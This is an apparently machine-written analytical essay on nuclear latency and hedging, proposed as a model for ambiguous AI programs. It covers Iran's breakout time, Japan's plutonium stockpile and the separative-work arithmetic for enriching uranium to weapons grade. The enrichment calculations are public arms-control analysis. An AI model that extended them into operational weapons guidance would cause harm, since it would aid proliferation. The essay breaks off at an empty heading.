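# Nuclear Hedging and Latent Capability as a Model for Deliberately Ambiguous AI Programs

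## What do latency, hedging and opacity mean?

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but has not built them, whatever it intends. Nuclear hedging is a deliberate strategy of keeping the option to build them fairly quickly, or of appearing to keep it. Under nuclear opacity, a state already has the weapons but neither confirms nor denies it. Together, the three terms describe most of the positions between having an enrichment plant and openly testing a bomb.

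People easily confuse the terms because states with different aims can own the same equipment. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have at some time operated a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, either of which can supply the material for a bomb. Ten of them have had nuclear weapons, and another 17 had a weapons program at some point. The other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) have only ever pursued nuclear energy. On this account, Japan has purely civilian aims, Iran has aspired to weapons, and Taiwan went back and forth. An outsider who knew exactly what equipment a country had would still have to guess what its government wants. The government may not have decided, since a cabinet can pay for an enrichment plant for years without settling whether it will want a bomb. Such a state is called an undecided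 hedger.

### Latency is about capability

Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, treats latency as the time a government would need to build a weapon, starting from what it has now, if it chose to. Latency in this sense is a matter of degree. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes a spectrum that runs from a uranium mine and a small research reactor near the bottom to large enrichment or reprocessing plants, expertise in the relevant explosives, and suitable missiles near the top.

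Definitions of nuclear latency differ in how much they count. Pilat (2014), in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, includes facilities, materials, expertise and the tacit knowledge that engineers gain by doing the work. Whitlark and Mehta ask only whether the state has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Their test is cruder, but it focuses on what matters most, fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium).

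Sagan shows what happens when people forget this. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons. He then described what would follow if they also had the fissile material. By 2005 Greenpeace had dropped that condition and was crediting him with the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months. Scholars made a similar mistake with more elaborate tools. One widely used data set scored countries on measures such as nitric acid production and whether they made cars and radios. It gave Trinidad and Tobago a higher nuclear latency score for 2001 than North Korea, which was five years away from its first nuclear test.

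### Hedging adds a purpose

Ariel Levite introduced hedging to the field as a developed concept in his 2002 article, *Never Say Never Again*. Levite, an Israeli scholar, was then a visiting fellow at Stanford and later held a senior policy post at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Forecasters in the 1960s had expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, but that many never emerged. Levite mainly credited the United States, for creating a political climate in which governments found it worthwhile to stop or slow down. He also thought scholars had paid too little attention to states that held back or reversed course, and he identified hedging as a national strategy between pursuit of the bomb and rollback.

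His definition, given in full in *Living with nuclear hedging* (Bowen and Moran, 2015), describes hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons". The option rests on the country's own technical capacity, and "relatively rapid" can mean anything from several weeks to a few years. Because appearing to keep the option is enough, the definition also covers a government whose option is partly bluff.

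Bowen and Moran shorten this to "latency with intent", and they note that Levite's account does not explain how an observer would recognize a hedger. A state can develop an advanced nuclear industry for entirely innocent reasons. Levite later argued, in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019), that intelligence estimates and academic studies had both tended towards alarm, often attributing a desire for nuclear weapons to states that had little or none. His concept corrects that bias only if people use it carefully, because "hedging" is still a claim about motive. Saying that a country wants the option of building a bomb can be much the same accusation as saying that it wants the bomb.

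These terms have no settled definitions. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) reserve "latency" for capabilities that accumulate unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military programs. On their rough scale, a latent state is more than two years from a weapon and a hedger more than six months. A "threshold state" could have at least one explosive device within three to six months of deciding to build one. The scheme is useful, but it makes motive part of the definition of latency, and motive is usually what is in dispute. The broader usage defines latency as capability alone, so an analyst can describe a state's facilities before arguing about their purpose.

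### Japan and Israel are different models

Japan is the usual example of latency and the most disputed example of hedging, because scholars disagree about whether its capability amounts to a strategy. It has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, though they see little public evidence of active plans to do so. Samuels and Schoff, who draw on Levite's concept of hedging to discuss Japan, note that Llewelyn Hughes rejects the label "nuclear hedging" but accepts that a Japanese bomb remains possible.

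Israel is the standard case of opacity, or *amimut* in Hebrew. Hymans (2010) writes in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* that Israel has had operational nuclear weapons probably since 1973 and perhaps since 1967, and still refuses to acknowledge them officially. Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel called this "opaque proliferation". They at first saw Israel as the first of a generation of opaque nuclear states, but Cohen later came to see it as unique.

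Writers on ambiguity often group Japan and Israel together too readily, since the two countries are ambiguous about different things. Outsiders cannot know whether Japan will ever decide to build nuclear weapons. Most experts already accept that Israel has them, but its government will not confirm it. A government that wanted to copy Japan would need a large civilian nuclear industry and a reputation for restraint, while one that wanted to copy Israel would need a finished arsenal and other powers willing not to raise the subject.

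### From uranium to a warhead

The first step towards a nuclear weapon is to get fissile material, and there are two ways to do it. One is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which is of little use for a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of the useful isotope, uranium-235, today with fast-spinning centrifuges. Hamidi (2025), in *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status*, gives the usual levels as 3 to 5 percent for power reactors and 70 to 90 percent for weapons. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. The other way is to run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel.

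The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Analysts usually use "breakout time" to mean the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

The next step is weaponization, in which engineers turn the material into metal, shape it into a core, and build a device around the core that sets off the chain reaction at the right instant. Delivery means making the weapon small and sturdy enough for a missile or an aircraft. Levite and Dalton add the work of running an arsenal, which includes command arrangements, training, storage and security.

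Some of these steps look much more innocent than others. Enrichment makes reactor fuel, reprocessing recovers plutonium that reactors can use again, and missiles can carry conventional warheads. Levite and Dalton list more suspicious activities that have few legitimate civilian uses: enriching uranium beyond 20 percent, converting uranium or plutonium into metal, and casting that metal. But highly enriched uranium is also used to make medical isotopes, and Hamidi cites an IAEA report for 2022 that lists 156 significant quantities of it, at least 3.9 tonnes, under safeguards in states without nuclear weapons.

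Producing fissile material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and also the easiest to justify as civilian. If it had no peaceful use, latency would be rare and would be evidence that a state wanted a bomb.

### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. All other members promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

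The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "manufacture". Levite and Dalton conclude that a state can come within a few months of a bomb without breaking the treaty, and they say the negotiators understood this. Many governments would renounce the weapon only if they could keep a way back to it, and the treaty lets a member withdraw on ninety days' notice. Some specialists want a stricter reading. Hymans describes an argument by Henry Sokolski and colleagues that nobody could give timely warning once a state holds a significant quantity of nuclear material, so the ban on weapons must already cover the material. The concern about warning is reasonable, but the argument is hard to accept as an account of how governments apply the treaty, because Japan has held far more than one significant quantity for years as a member in good standing.

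Under safeguards, the IAEA checks whether a state's declaration of its nuclear material and activities is correct and complete. Levite and Dalton write that no international body has a formal mandate to assess weaponization or delivery. The limit is less clear in practice, since the IAEA published 14 pages in 2011 on possible military work in Iran. Still, a physicist who studies implosions without using uranium is mostly outside the inspectors' remit.

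### When does a state become nuclear?

If the law leaves the line vague, a technical milestone could perhaps define it. The three main candidates are enough fissile material for a bomb, an assembled device, and a successful test.

The argument for counting material goes back to the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that a government within weeks, days or hours of being able to use a nuclear weapon in effect has one. ElBaradei made a similar point in 2004. When a reporter pressed him on whether North Korea had made weapons or only the material for them, he asked what the difference was.

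Hymans thinks there is a large difference between having a stock of plutonium and having a bomb, and his main example is North Korea. From the early 1990s, American intelligence credited the country with one or possibly two bombs because it had probably separated enough plutonium. When North Korea tested a device in 2006, the yield was probably below one kiloton, the weakest first test on record. It was also doubtful whether the country had separated that much plutonium in the first place. Documents that North Korea handed over in 2008 reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992, whereas Sagan, writing in the same year as Hymans, states that the IAEA had found removals in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The two scholars' disagreement on such a basic fact tends to support Hymans's complaint that counting material involves a great deal of guesswork.

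A test is public, and governments find it hard to explain away. It is also the marker the NPT uses. But a state can have a bomb without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and Israel has apparently never tested a bomb, though some writers, including Hamidi, attribute a secret 1979 test to it.

An assembled device is in principle the right thing to look for, but outsiders can rarely see one, and assembly can be a minor last step. India and Pakistan are believed to store their warheads apart from their missiles. Levite and Dalton consider a state past the threshold once it has made the cores and the other components, even if it has never put them together. They use "threshold" for a stage before a state has a weapon, whereas Hymans asks at what point it has one.

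Hymans keeps the nuclear test as the standard for calling a state nuclear, but adds what he calls an asterisk. Of the ten states generally thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, all those with civilian-run programs tested before they put weapons into service. Only Israel and Pakistan apparently did not, and both had military-run programs. He would therefore treat an untested state as non-nuclear, but with less confidence if the military runs its program and it has a significant quantity of fissile material. Two exceptions are thin evidence for a rule, and Hymans calls the finding tentative. He is still right that counting material produces false alarms and counting tests misses some arsenals, so a government's choice between them depends on which mistake it fears more.

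Hymans and Gratias (2013) contrast President Obama's red line for Iran, which was a nuclear weapon, with Prime Minister Netanyahu's, which was nuclear weapons *capability*. They argue that the second implicitly treats a significant quantity as equivalent to a bomb. Hamidi doubts that any technical marker can determine whether a state is nuclear, because that status depends partly on recognition. Iran's president declared his country a "nuclear state" in 2010 on the basis of uranium enriched to 20 percent, while Israel has an arsenal but does not claim that status. This argument is persuasive about diplomacy but less useful to a defense ministry that needs to know how many weeks it has to respond.

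### The AI terms

A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Developers train the model by passing huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Running the trained model means giving it a new question or task and using the weights to compute an answer. Both stages use compute, meaning chips and the calculations they perform. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute in one concentrated effort. A single answer takes very little, but the total adds up when millions of people use the model or thousands of copies run at once. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

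"Frontier AI" means the most capable models at a given time. Some proposals would cap it by limiting training compute or what the finished model can do. Others would pause the training of stronger models. No international agreement of either kind is in force, and AI has no equivalent of the NPT's promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons. A state that stays just short of a forbidden AI system is therefore hypothetical. The phrase "AI latency" does not always presuppose a ban. In a 2026 proposal for Europe, it refers to a fallback system that nobody has forbidden.

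## How is the distance to a bomb measured?

Analysts usually express a single country's distance to a bomb as breakout time. In the simplest calculation, they divide the enrichment work still needed for one bomb's worth of uranium by the work the country's centrifuges can do in a year. The inputs are uncertain enough that two competent analysts can look at the same plant and give answers months apart.

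### Separative work

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into two streams. The product contains a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed did, and the waste (or "tails") contains a lower share. Kilograms of product are a poor measure of the plant's effort, because the same machine running in the same way achieves more or less enrichment depending on what goes into it. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace the solution to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave every mixture of the two isotopes a "value". Separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

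S = P · V(p) + W · V(w) − F · V(f)

Here S is the separative work. P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each, written as fractions. V is the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

In this function, x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope, so S also counts the work of removing uranium-235 from the waste. V has no units, so S is measured in kilograms. Each kilogram is one separative work unit, or SWU.

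Enrichment conserves uranium, so F = P + W and F · f = P · p + W · w. An analyst who chooses the amount of product and the three concentrations can calculate everything else.

The IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kg, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Barzashka and Oelrich assume a feed of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and waste that is 0.3 percent. The plant then needs about 6,062 kg of feed and discards about 6,035 kg as waste. The value per kilogram is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass and subtracting the feed from the other two gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or 5,360 separative work units (SWU).

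Most of that work goes into the first few percentage points of enrichment. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent, only 19 of those 140 are left, and at 20 percent, only four. By the time the uranium is good enough for a power reactor, the plant has removed most of the unwanted atoms, and it had to process tonnes of material to do so. According to an MIT course note, separative work in an ideal cascade (a set of linked centrifuges) is proportional to the total amount of material flowing through the machines.

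For a hypothetical plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year and always leaves 0.3 percent in the waste, the formula gives these figures for one significant quantity at 90 percent:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | 0% | 13 months |
| 5% | 530 kg | 1,543 SWU | 71% | 16 weeks |
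| 20% | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

The percentages in the first column are therefore easy to misread. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

### Ten bombs' worth

In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The IAEA inferred the rest from information Iran provided and from how the plants had operated in the past.

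A stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235. At 25 kg per significant quantity, that is 10.6, or ten whole significant quantities. Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, also reports for Reuters that the material would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. One significant quantity takes about 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent enrichment, the same figure that The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes* gives for a single bomb.

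This shortcut assumes that no uranium-235 ends up in the waste. If the waste were 5 percent uranium-235, each significant quantity would take 43 kg of the stock and 86 SWU, and the stock would still be enough for ten. If the waste were 20 percent uranium-235, each would take only 62 SWU but 49 kg of the stock, which would then be enough for nine. A government in a hurry might well accept nine bombs' worth to get the first one sooner. Even at 5 percent, all ten would take about 855 SWU, less than a sixth of the work needed to make one from natural uranium.

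The estimated number of bombs also depends on whether a figure refers to uranium or to a compound containing it. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a U.S. Congressional Research Service report, describes the stock as 440.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The IAEA's figure is for the uranium in that gas. Uranium makes up only about 67.6 percent of the compound by weight, so a reader who took the report's wording literally would calculate seven bombs instead of ten.

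"Ten bombs" is also shorthand for ten significant quantities of material. The significant quantity is a planning figure for inspectors that allows for losses in manufacturing. The amount in an actual weapon varies, and a country building its first would probably need at least one significant quantity.

Nobody has been able to replace the June 2025 estimate. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA reported that it could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it had lost access to the workshops that make them. Any calculation of Iran's breakout time today therefore relies on guesses about how much enrichment work remains and how much capacity Iran has to do it.

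### What moves the answer

Doubling a plant's capacity halves the breakout time, so the number and quality of its centrifuges matter. Before the strikes, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges of four types installed. In *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes that outsiders know the performance of the oldest type, the IR-1, fairly well from more than a decade of inspection reports. There is no comparable public record for the newer models. Analysts must also guess how fast operators could rearrange the machines for higher enrichment, how many would break, how many more they could install, and how much uranium they would lose in making the weapon. Many estimates assume the worst case on these points, which is sensible for a defense ministry but can mislead members of the public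 who take the result as a forecast.

The share of uranium-235 a plant leaves in its waste can affect its bomb output as much as its centrifuges do. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant with a capacity of about 109,000 SWU a year, just enough to fuel one large power reactor. Starting from natural uranium, it could make material for 20 bombs a year. Starting from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 percent, it could make enough for 52 if it left 0.3 percent in the waste, and for 85 if it left 1.2 percent. Leaving 1.2 percent discards 30 percent of the uranium-235 instead of 7.5 percent. A country with plenty of low-enriched uranium can accept this loss, which is why arms-control agreements limit uranium stocks as well as centrifuges.

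Estimates also differ in their endpoint. Breakout time usually ends at weapons-grade uranium, which is still a gas. The IAEA's safeguards glossary follows a state's possible "acquisition path" one step further, to a significant quantity in metal form, without judging whether the state intends to take that path. In American estimates of the time to a weapon, "weapon" has generally meant a device suitable for a test explosion. Fitting a warhead to a missile would take longer. A government would also be unlikely to risk breaking out for a single untested bomb, and if it planned for several, it would have to produce more material first.

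Estimates for the steps after enrichment are much rougher. When negotiators finished the 2015 nuclear deal, U.S. intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for weaponization, and a State Department official gave roughly the same figure in 2022. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran would need several months to produce a weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions. An Israeli assessment that leaked in 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb.

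The American estimate assumed that Iran could enrich uranium and work on the device at the same time, so the total time depended on the slower job. In 2015 each job would have taken about a year, and so would the bomb. By 2022 enrichment would have taken as little as a week, but the total was still about a year because work on the device would have taken that long. Politicians who treated the one-week figure as the time to a bomb were wrong.

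The fall was not harmless. Weaponization is easier to hide and harder to track than enrichment at an inspected plant. Once a state has made its weapons-grade uranium and moved it somewhere secret, outsiders have lost their best chance to see what is happening and step in. Breakout time is therefore more useful as a guide to warning time, the part of the breakout that remains after others notice it, than as a measure of how soon a country could have a weapon.

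The IAEA's goal, which it restated to Iran in July 2025, is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. That leaves eleven months to respond if the breakout time is a year, but if it is a week, inspectors who only met the goal could arrive three weeks late. American and IAEA officials have said they were confident of catching an attempt, but with margins this small, the frequency of inspections matters more than refining the formula further.

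### The one-year target

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, made breakout time a design target. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The negotiators set limits to extend that to at least a year. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. A stock of that size contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to produce most of the material for a bomb from natural uranium.

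Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the year was meant to give other countries time to organize a response. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had also helped in explaining the deal and "selling it politically". A year is a reasonable length of time for diplomacy, sanctions or military preparations, but the physics doesn't require that number.

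President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. Estimates of the breakout time fell to between three and six months by June 2020 and to as little as a week by March 2022. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

State Department officials say that reimposing the old limits would no longer restore the full one-year breakout time, because Iran has learned to run better centrifuges. *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, singles out that experience and Iran's production of 60 percent enriched uranium, which began in April 2021. Iran's engineers would keep what they have learned even if an agreement removed the centrifuges and shipped the uranium abroad.

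A more basic criticism is that the one-year target assumed Iran would make bomb material at its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that inspectors would almost certainly detect such an attempt, and that Iran would probably use secret facilities instead. The calculation could not account for those facilities because their capacity would be unknown.

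This objection is right about the number but weaker against the limits behind it. A secret plant still needs uranium to enrich. To make one bomb's worth in a year, it would need a capacity of 5,360 SWU if it started from natural uranium, but only 86 SWU if it started from 43 kg of diverted uranium enriched to 60 percent. A smaller plant is easier to hide, so keeping the declared stock small and weakly enriched makes the secret route harder too. The deal also added monitoring, and neither the U.S. government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret Iranian production of fissile material.

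Still, the distinction between declared and secret plants has become less clear. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

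Even a perfect breakout estimate would measure only capability, not intent. Iran's breakout time fell by at least half between 2019 and mid-2020, but in 2020 the State Department assessed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

### Comparing countries

Nobody can run this calculation for every country over several decades because the data on stocks and machines do not exist. Scholars who want to compare states usually count facilities instead. The best-known effort is the Nuclear Latency dataset by Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015). They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, assuming that a country without one was unlikely to manage an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They then searched each country for such plants and required at least two independent sources for each plant.

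Fuhrmann and Tkach listed 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012. For each one, they recorded the years of construction and operation, the technology and the size (laboratory, pilot or commercial). They also noted whether it had a military purpose, whether the state began it in secret, whether it was under safeguards, and whether foreigners helped to build it or owned part of it. By their count, 31 countries had developed the capacity to make fissile material, and 10 of them went on to build nuclear weapons. Twenty-one of the 31 had built at least one plant in secret, which gives some support to the worry about hidden plants.

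The totals have changed slightly since then. A later release of Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants, and Fuhrmann (2024) counts 33 countries in *Influence Without Arms*, close to Whitlark and Mehta's 32. Earlier estimates varied much more, from 34 countries to as many as 69, mostly because scholars relied on proxies such as industrial statistics or civilian reactors.

Engineers have tried to measure this distance in time. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a thesis at Texas A&M University, presents a tool for estimating how long a state would need to build a weapon by different technical routes. When applied to South Korea, the tool showed that a commercial enrichment plant, or either of two kinds of reprocessing, would shorten the time. It can also model which route a government would prefer, but this requires many more assumptions. A precise estimate in months may therefore depend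 on a guess about how a government makes decisions.

Counting plants avoids some of that guesswork but leaves out a lot. Under the broadest test, Yugoslavia's laboratory-scale plants gave it the same status as Japan, although users of the dataset can filter by size. The number of plants is also an unreliable guide to output. Israel and North Korea both made enough material for bombs without a commercial plant.

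A list of buildings also cannot show whether a country has people who can turn the material into a weapon, or an organization that can coordinate them. Iran had thousands of centrifuges in 2022, but American officials still estimated that weaponization would take about a year, partly because of gaps in Iranian knowledge. These skills come from practice, and outsiders have no obvious way to count them.

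Political will is harder still to observe. Fuhrmann and Tkach classed a plant as military if their sources tied it to a weapons program, if it made or was meant to make material for bombs, or if the armed forces helped to build or run it. Japan's plants are civilian by that test, like those of the Netherlands, though Fuhrmann and Tkach think Japan may have built its plants as a hedge. When Fuhrmann later studied how rivals respond to latent states, he had to judge separately whether each government was racing for a weapon or holding back.

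## Is Japan's nuclear capability a deliberate hedge?

Japan has far more separated plutonium than any other country without nuclear weapons. It acquired the plutonium through a civilian energy program, keeps it under international inspection, and says it is only for fuel. Since the 1990s, analysts have wondered whether Japan also wants to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons.

### The plutonium and the plants

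Japan's energy planners chose a closed fuel cycle, which blends plutonium from reprocessed spent fuel with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) for reactors. Albessard's *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a paper for the French think tank Ifri, traces the program to the oil crises of the 1970s, when Japan wanted to depend less on imported fossil fuels. No other non-nuclear member of the NPT has a plutonium program on this scale.

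The cycle is still not closed. Japan is decommissioning its older reprocessing plant at Tokai, and its much larger one at Rokkasho is unfinished. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected builders to complete Rokkasho by March 2027. The plant would then recover up to 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in fiscal 2027 and up to 1.4 tonnes in fiscal 2028. But the factory meant to turn this plutonium into fuel will not start production until fiscal 2030. The Commission therefore expects Japan's stock to grow to as much as 45 tonnes by March 2029, although its policy since 2018 has been to reduce the stock.

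*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists Japan's stock of separated plutonium as 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Only 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, while Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8 tonnes. British and French plants had separated that plutonium from Japanese spent fuel under contract. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and loaded none into a reactor for use, but the domestic stock still rose by 1.3 tonnes because a power company brought finished fuel home from France. For comparison, Germany reported practically no separated plutonium at the end of 2024, and Switzerland reported less than 2 kg.

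Japan also has long experience with solid-fuel rockets, most recently the Epsilon satellite launcher. Solid fuel suits military missiles because crews can store a loaded rocket for years and fire it at short notice. But a satellite launcher does not have to return its payload intact, so a Japanese nuclear missile would still need a re-entry vehicle and a warhead small enough to fit inside it. Japan's newest long-range weapons are conventional. In March 2026 it deployed the first upgraded Type 12 missiles, which should have a range of more than 1,000 km.

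### 1,239 significant quantities

There are 9,911 kg of plutonium in Japan. At 8 kg per significant quantity, that is about 1,239 significant quantities, which can defensibly be described as material for more than a thousand bombs. But the size of the stockpile is almost no help in judging how close Japan is to having even one bomb.

One reason is the quality of the plutonium. Only 67 percent of it is plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the isotopes that fission most readily, whereas plutonium made for weapons is usually more than 90 percent plutonium-239. Most of the rest is plutonium-240, which releases stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off more heat and radiation, so a core made from it is harder to handle. These problems would make a bomb harder for a first-time designer to build, but they do not rule one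 out. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg figure to reactor-grade plutonium, and the U.S. government has said that it successfully tested a device made with such plutonium in 1962.

The form of the plutonium would also slow Japan down. About 7.7 tonnes are at the reprocessing and fuel plants, mostly as mixed-oxide (MOX) powder, and nearly all the rest is in fresh fuel assemblies. Chemists would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium and turn it into metal before anyone could shape a weapon core. That is much easier than reprocessing spent fuel, because fresh MOX is not intensely radioactive, but it would still take time and a suitable facility.

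All of this would have to happen at sites that IAEA inspectors visit, or after workers had removed the plutonium from them. The accounting is fairly tight. In 2025 the measured stock at the reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg below the amount calculated from the records, a gap of less than half a significant quantity. The Cabinet Office says such gaps can come from measurement error or from powder that sticks to equipment. Japan could expel the inspectors, but that would reveal its intentions.

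The largest gap is probably in weaponization. Albessard writes that Japan has not fully mastered the detonation, metallurgy and miniaturization that a weapon requires. Plutonium makes the task harder because it needs an implosion device rather than the simpler design of the Hiroshima bomb. His view is hard to reconcile with Levite and Dalton's estimate that Japan could probably have a weapon within months. Japanese industry may well learn quickly, but American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year for weaponization, and Iran had worked on the problem before. Levite and Dalton's estimate therefore depends on Japan's general engineering skill making up for its lack of practice.

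In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities during 2025. Its inspectors had found no sign that Japan had diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities. This is good evidence against a secret bomb program, but it shows almost nothing about whether Japan wants the option of building a bomb, or why. A government keeping its plutonium as insurance would have every reason to comply, because good standing allows it to keep the plutonium. It would pass the inspection every year until it decided to build a bomb, so the results can't distinguish it from a government that has renounced the bomb for good.

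### The evidence for a hedge

People who think Japan is hedging start with a series of internal studies. Officials in the foreign and defense ministries examined the nuclear question several times, most notably in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and their work came to light in the 1990s. The early studies count against the view that Japan had simply ruled out the bomb. *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu, 2026) describes how Prime Minister Eisaku Sato secretly explored between 1968 and 1970 whether Japan could and should develop the ability to make nuclear weapons, while publicly promising that it would never have them. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, and other governments were pressing Japan to sign the NPT, so he had reasons to find out what he would be giving up.

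Prominent Japanese conservatives, including prime ministers from Nobusuke Kishi in the 1950s to Shinzo Abe more recently, have also asserted that Japan has the capability to build nuclear weapons. Under Levite's definition, a state can hedge merely by appearing to keep the option open, and a prime minister's remark may be the easiest way to do that. Albessard plays down these statements but accepts that they can be read as signals to Japan's rivals and to the United States.

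He cites Samuels and Schoff's 2015 article, *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, for the view that the plutonium program is central to a strategy of developing and maintaining what Japan would need for a weapon, so that a future government could build one if it chose. This would explain why officials repeatedly studied building a bomb and decided against it, but kept the plants.

### The evidence for a by-product

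Albessard replies that none of the three studies supported building a Japanese bomb. Each time, the officials judged that the drawbacks and constraints would outweigh the benefits. He adds that it is still impossible to prove that anyone at the top of the Japanese government coordinated a strategy of latency. He sees instead a considered decision against the bomb that successive governments have renewed since the 1960s.

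He gives several reasons why they would keep renewing it. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. Most Japanese voters oppose a bomb, and some of the people who would have to build it would be reluctant. Japan could also face sanctions and damage its alliance with the United States, which has privately assured it of nuclear protection since at least 1965. And Japan would be less safe while it was building the bomb, because China, North Korea and Russia would almost certainly notice the program before Japan had a weapon to deter them with.

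These are good reasons not to build a bomb, but they are a weaker answer to Samuels and Schoff, who could accept all of them. A government that finds the bomb too costly today may still want the option of building it later. The legal limits would slow it down but not stop it, since the Japanese parliament can amend the Basic Act and the NPT allows withdrawal. The lack of proof doesn't settle much either, because a strategy that depends on ambiguity would leave few documents. Unfortunately, this also means that a lack of documents could never disprove the claim that Japan is hedging.

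The physical evidence supports Albessard's side more strongly than the studies do. If Japanese leaders had set out to shorten the path to a bomb, they would probably have worked quietly on metallurgy and explosives, which cost little and take time to learn. By his account, Japan lacks these skills. It has plenty of plutonium, but the amount makes little sense as a hedge. About 100 kg would be enough for a first arsenal of a dozen weapons. Japan has a hundred times that much at home and another 34.5 tonnes in Britain and France, where a government in a crisis would struggle to retrieve it. The stockpile looks much more like the result of committing to reprocessing and then failing to use the plutonium as fast as planned.

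### A hedge that nobody designed

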